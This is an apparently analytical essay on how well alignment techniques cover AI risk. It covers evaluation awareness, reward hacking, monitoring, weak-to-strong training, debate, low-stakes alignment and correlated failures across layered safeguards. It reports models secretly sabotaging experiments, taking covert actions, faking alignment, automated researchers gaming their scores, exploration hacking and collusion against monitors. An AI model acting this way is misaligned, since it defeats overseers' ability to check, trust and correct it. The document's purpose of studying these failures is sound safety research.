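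A separate study gives weak evidence in the same direction. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve models, for 20 runs each, in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment they might object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its runs, while ten of the other models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion (58%) and 4 of the 8 where it didn't (50%). With so few runs, the true difference could easily go either way. Lynch and colleagues also can't rule out that the suspicion and the sabotage had a common source, with the model recognising the test in both groups of runs but mentioning it in only one.

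This evidence does not establish that Mythos 5.2 behaves well in real use. The replays show that a model which attacks in tests may well attack outside them too, but not that good behavior in tests carries over. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The explanation matters for coverage because an improvement from training should last in real use, while one from test awareness might not.

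The type of test a model believes it is in may also matter. A model has an excuse to attack if it believes the scenario is only a simulation, but a reason to hold back if it believes somebody is checking its values. A single score for evaluation awareness would mix these beliefs, even though they push the measured rate of attacks in opposite directions.

### Good behaviour that stays in the chat window

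A technique can fail even when it is running and the model suspects nothing, because the model learned something narrower than its trainers intended.

The clearest demonstration comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). It studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by making a broken program appear to pass its tests. The researchers trained a model in coding environments where it could cheat this way. Once it had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time.

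The team then applied ordinary RLHF safety training, using prompts that looked like normal chat. The model behaved well in chat-like tests afterward, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the expected harm from such a model comes from chat and 70% from agentic work, and that the training removes 90% of the harm from chat and none of the harm from agentic work. A developer that tests only in chat will report 90% coverage, but the training covers only 27% of the total expected harm (90% of 30%).

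Three remedies worked in the study: preventing the model from cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, cut the final misalignment by 75–90%, apparently because the model no longer learned to think of itself as a rule-breaker. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists it as a backup measure in the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also warns there that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models in the study, and that this significantly limits Anthropic's confidence that the findings apply.

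OpenAI and Apollo Research got a more encouraging result with the anti-scheming training mentioned in the opening section. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information the user would want, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. After the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both, so the effect carried over to unfamiliar tests.

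The improvement may not fully carry over outside tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions and that unawareness raised it, so they could not rule out that awareness produced part of the improvement. The replays of Mythos 5 did not show an effect in this direction. The difference could come from the models or from the tasks, since an honesty test is easier to recognise as a check on the model's values than a hacking exercise is.

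If half of the apparent 97% reduction came from test awareness that would be absent in real use, o3's covert action rate there would be about 6.7%, a 48% reduction. The technique would still be useful, but it would leave nearly seventeen times as many covert actions as the test suggested.

### Looking at real use

The most direct remedy is to check what models do in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI, besides running fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, the kind of mistake that caused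 the classifier gap.

Audits of real use avoid much of the problem of models suspecting a test, but they find harm after it has begun, which is acceptable for covert shortcuts in code but not for a biological weapon. They also depend on seeing what the model did and why. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found that many are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. An audit that worked well on last year's model may therefore miss more on this year's.

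Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI advises people who build test environments to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. To check realism, developers can mix transcripts from tests and real use and ask the model to sort them. If it does no better than guessing, the test is probably realistic enough, but if it gets 90% right, they know before running the full evaluation that they should distrust the result. Lynch and colleagues used a weaker check by choosing their main examples from runs in which the model never mentioned a test. They say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness, and a model that has learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning would pass the check.

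Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The most realistic way to test whether a model will attack strangers is to connect it to them, and UK AISI's July exercise came too close to doing that. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

### Planting failures on purpose

A third method is to plant failures and count how many the safeguards catch. If a developer hides 50 known examples of misbehaviour among its ordinary logs and the monitor finds 40, its catch rate is about 80%. If the same monitor finds 4 real incidents, the best estimate is that 5 occurred.

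Anthropic came close to doing this by accident. After its first scan for break-ins missed one of the four now known, it ran the much larger search described earlier, which found all four again. The known incidents served as planted failures. But a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is compatible with missing about half of them. Planting a few dozen examples among the 481 million transcripts would have taken very little work and given a much more precise estimate of the share the search catches.

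The same goes for the review of the contractors' conversations. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts, but that number means little unless we know how many harmful ones it would have missed. In its April update, Anthropic says it had not measured how well it detects training environments that reward cheating. It found and fixed many, and it knows it missed some. Anthropic could measure its catch rate by planting flawed environments and counting how many it finds.

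Planted failures only resemble failures that somebody thought of, so a technique that catches 80% of them may catch a much smaller share when a model is trying to avoid notice. Testing only part of a system can also mislead. Anthropic corrected its April update three days after publication to make clear that its red team had tested only one key component of its training monitor. A component can work perfectly but receive no data because of a setting elsewhere, which is roughly what happened on the feedback platforms.

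A harmless test request written to trigger the classifier would have exposed the gap on the first day if someone had sent it through those platforms. But someone would have had to think of testing them, and Anthropic's list of risks in February didn't include them. A developer can find such a gap without knowing where to look by comparing the number of exchanges its models took part in with the number the classifier read. Here the difference was 133 million exchanges, which would have been hard to miss.

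## When does solving a special case help with the general problem?

Nobody can yet test an alignment technique on an AI system far more capable than the people overseeing it. Researchers who worry about such systems instead study special cases, versions of the problem with easier inputs or extra assumptions. A technique can solve its special case completely and still cover very little of the general problem, so it helps to know what kind of special case the technique solves.

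- A restricted case asks the same question, but only about easier inputs.
- A relaxed problem grants an extra assumption, such as that a reliable judge is available.
- A subproblem is one part that every full solution needs.

A method that works on a restricted set of inputs may depend on whatever makes those inputs easy. If a problem has been relaxed by adding an assumption, a solution to it is of little use until somebody makes that assumption true. Solving a subproblem is progress, but most of the difficulty may be in the other parts, and researchers disagree about which parts are hard.

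### 2-SAT and 3-SAT

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is an exact example from computer science. The problem is to decide whether you can make a formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)" true by setting each letter to true or false. With 100 letters there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, far too many to try one by one.

2-SAT is easy because each bracket contains at most two terms. If "(a or b)" has to be true and a is false, then b must be true. Every bracket gives implications like this, which a computer can record as arrows and follow. No assignment makes the formula true exactly when, for some letter, the arrows lead from true to false and back again. Checking this takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

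In 3-SAT, a bracket may contain three terms. If a is false in "(a or b or c)", then b or c must be true, but the bracket doesn't determine which. The forced moves stop there because the solver has to choose which to try, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of such choices.

Allowing a third term in each bracket brings back the full difficulty of SAT, because a longer bracket can be rewritten as several short ones. For example, "(a or b or c or d)" becomes "(a or b or z) and (not z or c or d)", where z is a new letter. If z is false, a or b has to be true, and if z is true, c or d has to be. A similar trick handles formulas that don't start out as a list of brackets. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore be a fast method for all of SAT. Computer scientists have had a fast method for 2-SAT for decades, but it hasn't made the general problem any easier.

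Two questions to ask about a solved special case are whether anyone can reduce the general problem to it and which step of the solution uses the restriction.

If the answer to the first question is no, a special case can still help when a problem breaks the restriction in only a few places. Suppose a formula has thousands of two-term brackets and ten three-term ones. A computer can try every way of choosing one true term from each of the ten, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 problems in 2-SAT form, and solve them all quickly. A hundred three-term brackets would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ problems, which is too many to solve this way.

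### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Weak-to-strong training is meant for a future in which people supervise models smarter than they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied a version that OpenAI could already test, with a small model supervising a large one. Both are cases of a weak teacher with a strong student, but success in one doesn't guarantee success in the other, just as a fast algorithm for 2-SAT doesn't guarantee one for 3-SAT.

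The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a weak teacher on correct labels and have it label new examples. They train a strong student on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. They also train a copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find the ceiling, or how well the student could have done. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

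If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 74% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70.

PGR is useful for comparing training methods, but it doesn't measure how much of the alignment problem a technique covers. The student still gets 26% of answers wrong, and a student with a perfect PGR would get 20% wrong. PGR doesn't show whether those wrong answers are harmless or disastrous. It is also unstable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is narrow. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody will have for questions people can't answer.

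PGR can also count what the student already knew as the teacher's contribution. *Trust Functions* instead uses recovery, which measures from the untrained student's accuracy rather than the teacher's. The accuracy figures below are for a 13-billion-parameter student answering general-knowledge questions, trained by a teacher that got 43.1% of them right.

| How researchers trained the student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
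|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Teacher's labels, unfiltered | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Teacher's labels, filtered | 80.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

The unfiltered labels improved the student by less than one point, but its PGR is 0.83. Anyone comparing results from different papers should check which starting point each paper used.

### Why the students beat their teachers

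In 2023 Burns and colleagues found that strong models (students) trained on labels from weaker models (teachers) almost always outperformed their teachers, but by how much depended on the task. They measured this with performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels that the student closed. On 22 language tasks, PGR was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero when the teacher was very weak. On the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, the task closest to real alignment work, it was usually about 0.1. Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest teacher and strongest student, but this method did not work on every task.

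One of their smaller experiments shows which step depends on the restriction. The researchers added the teacher's verdict to the end of every question, so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence reward it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. So in the ordinary experiments, students did better than their teachers largely because they were bad at predicting their teachers' mistakes. A superhuman model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, and training could teach it to repeat them.

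A second difference, which Burns and colleagues point out, is that their student models had been trained on plenty of human text about questions like those in the tests, so the right answers were probably easy to elicit. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to elicit.

### The results of 2026

*Trust Functions* nearly closes the gap on its own tasks. Its method trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, then keeps only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on these labels did about as well as students trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, and better in one. The largest student had 14 billion parameters.

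The filter itself needs some correct labels for the same type of task, and it works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs the teacher's activations, and a human teacher has none that a network could read, so someone would have to find another signal of when people are right.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that could run experiments and share findings. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

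That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the automated researchers could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep the ones that scored well. The tests on new subjects are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse.

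The gains did not hold when the team moved to a much larger model. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and got an improvement of half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic describes this as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial does not show how the 0.97 method would perform. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. This single trial is weak evidence, but it is the only one of these tests run on a commercial model.

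A later study had more success with larger models on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. For each failure, the leading method improved results on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising against only one benchmark did not yield gains that generalised, so the variety of tests mattered.

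This is good evidence that automated researchers can fix failures that people already know how to measure. However, the study relied on benchmarks to separate good answers from bad ones, and weak-to-strong training is for cases in which nobody can tell them apart. A factor of 4.7 is also small compared with the example Burns and colleagues give when describing their plan's assumptions, which is a gap in effective computing power of up to a factor of 10,000.

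If people could train a superhuman model as well with their own flawed labels as with perfect ones, that would solve the labelling problem. The model could still behave well in training as a means to some other goal, so Burns and colleagues assume that it is not deceptively aligned before the training starts. They also assume that the concept they elicit from the model, such as honesty, stays reliable when developers train another model to score well on it. A developer with a perfect PGR would still have to show that both assumptions hold.

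### What the debate theorems prove

Debate has stronger mathematical support. In the original 2018 proposal, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues assumed two debaters with unlimited computing power who always play the best strategy. If the debaters can also cross-examine each other, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for the judge to read.

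The debaters divide up the proof so that the judge doesn't have to read all of it. Suppose Alice's argument has a million steps and Bob says that one is wrong. Alice splits the argument in half, Bob picks the half with the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

This depends on Bob being able to find the mistake. He always can with unlimited computing power, so this is the step that uses the extra assumption. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

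Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate obfuscation in debate with prime numbers. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows she is wrong but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has to choose the range where she is lying, then choose again among ten smaller ranges within it, and so on. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance each time, and his chance of being right in all 300 rounds is about 10⁻³⁰⁰, so Alice wins even though both of them know her claim is false.

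One answer is to require the debaters to write out the argument in full instead of splitting it. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier protocol, does this, and an honest debater can then win without vast computing power. But someone proposing a large change to a program would have to document every part of it in advance, which removes most of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Betting on the mistake

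In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now only gives the probability that each is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue with that smaller claim, and Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right.

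In the example with ten ranges, hiding the false claim from Bob no longer helps Alice, because she doesn't know which claim it is either. Bob can say that exactly one of her ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, to which Bob gave 90%, so his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

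Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every smaller claim and has a stable argument, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of levels in the debate, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors.
- Whatever Alice does, some Bob can hold her average earnings to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η smaller by using more computing power.

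Together, these mean that Alice earns the most by being right. If she must choose her strategy first and Bob responds to it as well as he can, she answers nearly every question correctly under the theorem's conditions.

Stability is the main new assumption. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion is wrong at most ρ × ε of the time when each smaller claim is wrong at most ε of the time. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. If an argument instead has 60 essential steps, ρ is 60, and the same 1% error rate could make the conclusion wrong 60% of the time.

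The protocol is much better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than to long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. If Alice can only find an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct, which makes debate less useful but not less safe.

The computing power Bob needs is another limit. It is a bounded multiple of Alice's, but that multiple grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 with two claims and about a billion with ten. Bob also has to keep η well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or the errors will outweigh Alice's reward for honesty. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that reward is 1/4,096. The computing power needed grows with the square of the denominator, which adds a factor of at least about 17 million. The theorem is most practical for short debates with very stable arguments.

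An earlier version of the proof had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed the error. Such errors are normal in mathematics, but they matter when a safety case rests on a recent proof.

### What the UK's safety-case sketch adds

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, mostly at UK AISI) sets out what else a developer would need. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, much like the sabotage pathway at the example company. The argument makes four claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well requires being mostly honest, the agent stays honest during use, and the company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

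The theorems bear mainly on the second claim and don't fully establish it. They show that debate can reproduce what human judges would conclude if they could examine every branch of the argument, but not that this conclusion would be true. Buhl and colleagues mention that a debater might use one word in two senses in different branches, which judges who saw only one branch at a time wouldn't notice. Some true conclusions, plausibly including an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail, may also be hard to defend step by step. The developer would need evidence that its judges have no systematic biases that a debater could exploit. It would also need a model that imitates those judges, because people can't judge every debate.

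The first claim has a larger gap. A model might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them, which is called exploration hacking. For instance, it might never make a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The theorem identifies the best strategies, but it can't show that a particular model has tried them. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up rewards in this way, and they say that nobody knows how to get robust ones. They have several ideas, such as training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed to see whether her reward drops. They don't think a developer could make a strong argument from the sketch yet.

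To keep the agent honest in use, the developer would continue training it through debate while it works. This depends on the setting, a data centre with no outside connection where the agent runs for perhaps 12 hours at a time before the developer resets everything. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements. If every part of the sketch succeeded, the developer would have an agent that is right about technical questions most of the time, in a setting where occasional errors do little damage. Debate alone would not make it safe to give the same agent control of something that a single bad decision could destroy.

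### Low-stakes alignment

The idea of a setting that tolerates mistakes comes from Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain it.

He also gives a formal version. Let m be the most that any single decision can matter, k the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is an AI whose total results fall short of an aligned AI's by no more than roughly m × k × √T. If m is 1 and k is 100, the shortfall is at most about 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is at most about a million, or 0.01 per decision. This limit on the average shortfall approaches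 zero as the AI makes more decisions.

Christiano argues that ordinary training could reach this goal if developers had a perfect objective, meaning a score that correctly rates every decision. He measures each bad decision by how much it would worsen the outcome if the AI made all its later decisions well. These losses add up exactly to the total shortfall, so training that reduces the loss from a typical decision also reduces the total. Mathematicians have proved the √T limit only for simpler systems than neural networks. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

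Assuming that an AI can do only a little damage before developers retrain it removes a lot of the difficulty. Developers no longer have to anticipate every strange situation, because they can retrain the AI after it handles one badly. A deceptive model that behaves well while waiting for one big opportunity never gets one. But the assumption holds only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, and those possibilities are a large part of what people fear.

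Christiano imagines a special case in which the world has so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. This case still includes the problem of judging decisions that people don't understand. AI could ruin such a world gradually if nobody could tell which steps were harmful, and retraining doesn't help if the objective rewards the harm.

The automated researchers are a good reason to doubt the claim, made in a reader's review under the post, that existing techniques have more or less solved the low-stakes problem. They worked in sandboxes with a precise numerical goal, and no single attempt mattered much, but they still found ways to raise their scores without doing the task. Some were supposed to judge programs with the weak teacher's help and ran the programs instead. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen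 and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They could recognise the tricks as cheating once they saw them, but that may not be possible with the work of a more capable system.

The low-stakes assumption has a practical advantage because it describes the AI's surroundings, not the AI. A developer can't simply decide that its model is honest, but it can limit the effects of any single decision by the model by keeping backups, delaying large changes or running the model offline. To that extent, developers can turn parts of the general problem into the case Christiano describes.

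The reduction fails when a single decision can't be undone. The example company's sabotage pathway has a 1% chance of a 3,000-unit loss, and a perfect solution to the low-stakes problem would not remove that risk unless the company first arranged its research so that no single result mattered so much. Christiano divides alignment into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and says he doesn't yet know how to state the second part precisely.

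The data centre in the debate sketch has the same difficulty. The developer can reset the machines every 12 hours, but the research papers they produce leave the data centre, and a false result about safety could affect every later model. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer hold several debates about each paper and use it only if it passes all of them, but extra debates add little protection against a bias that all the judges share.

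## Do several partial techniques add up to enough protection?

Running several debates adds little if all the judges share a bias, and the same problem affects every combination of partial techniques. Developers rarely rely on one protection. They train the model, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor its actions, so that one protection may catch what another misses. Dung and Mai describe the usual picture of this approach, called defence in depth, as a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which harm gets through only where the holes line up. They also calculate that, on the optimistic assumption that failures are independent, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases.

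### One condition that defeats every layer

Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a condition which holds 5% of the time defeats both layers, and that each still fails 10% of the time overall. In the other 95% of cases, each layer fails about 5.3% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The chance that both fail is then:

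0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The two layers fail together 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as independent layers would, although testing either layer alone would still show a 10% failure rate. A third layer with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate to 5.01%, and adding more such layers can't bring it below 5%.

One event can disable several safeguards at once. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure and have studied it for decades. The Fukushima Daiichi plant had many emergency diesel generators so that it would still have backup power if one failed, but in 2011 a tsunami disabled all but one of them.

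Layers can fail together even without an event like a tsunami. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. They asked what share of all the programs that such teams might write would fail on a given input. If that share is θ, two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

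joint failure = (mean failure rate)² + variance of θ across inputs

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, teams that never communicate will still fail together more often than independence predicts. In the example with two layers, the square of the mean is 0.01 and the variance is about 0.043, which again add up to 0.053.

Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, when 5 would be enough if failures were independent. On any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

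The formula assumes that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller relaxed this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and showed that deliberately different development methods make joint failure less likely. Their model replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose half of all attacks are in English and half are in computer code. One filter misses 20% of the English attacks and none of the others, and a second filter does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but no attack gets past both. If both filters instead missed 20% of the English attacks and none of the others, 2% of all attacks would get past both, twice the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

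### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Nancy Leveson, whose method of hazard analysis came up earlier, tested the independence assumption with John Knight in the 1980s. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. The students produced 27 programs, each of which passed 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran a million more.

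Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Their individual failure rates would have implied about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults. For instance, more than one programmer checked only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line.

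In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found joint failures on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. However, more than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting did not remove shared errors, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members made the same mistake.

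When failures are rare, a developer can't easily check whether two layers of protection fail independently. By the 3/n rule, showing that they fail together less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a joint failure, and the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers would have to be much rarer than that. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that has to be extremely reliable.

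### Do different language models fail differently?

Many AI protections use one language model to check another. Using models from several companies is an easy way to try to make these checks independent, but so far it has added much less independence than you would expect from the number of models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so these models may be less useful as backups for one another.

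*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured this among AI judges, which compare answers and pick the better one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.44 between the errors of six leading models. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Six judges are therefore equivalent to 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

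The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one. Weaker judges can therefore add independent evidence, but they are also wrong more often, and adding them did not always make the majority more accurate. People may be a better source of independent evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

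How the developer combines the checks also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer with 15 monitors can stop an action if any monitor flags it, instead of taking a vote. That would catch more sabotage but also raise more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the developer would stop between 1% and 15% of them, depending on how much the false alarms overlap.

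Under this rule, harm gets through only if every monitor misses it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof by Chen that the correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often that happens. For example, suppose three monitors each miss half of all attacks and any two of them fail independently, so the correlation between every pair is zero. If the third monitor misses an attack exactly when the other two agree (both miss it or both catch it), 25% of attacks get past all three, but if it misses an attack exactly when the other two disagree, none do.

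The exact correlations are uncertain too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six companies on 41 questions and found a correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 under a different grading method.

Developers can probably reduce the overlap in failures by choosing models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' answers. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs, but still more than chance would produce. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among programs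 from different models gave 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, compared with about 25% for programs from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a backup is most useful.

These studies cover exam questions, forecasts and code. They don't measure how often two monitors would miss the same sabotage, but they are a good reason not to assume that a second model halves the misses again.

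### Seven techniques and seven weaknesses

Dung and Mai apply the same question to alignment techniques themselves. They consider seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, whether in money or in lost performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
- Early deception: models develop a strong tendency to deceptive alignment early in training.
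- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Hard evaluation: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in a harmful way elsewhere.

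Three of the techniques have not come up yet. RLAIF is a version of RLHF in which an AI rates the outputs according to written principles. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs to solve, and a new AI learns from the combined result.

In the table, ✓ means the technique does not have the weakness, ✗ means it does, and ? means the answer is unclear.

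| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
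| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

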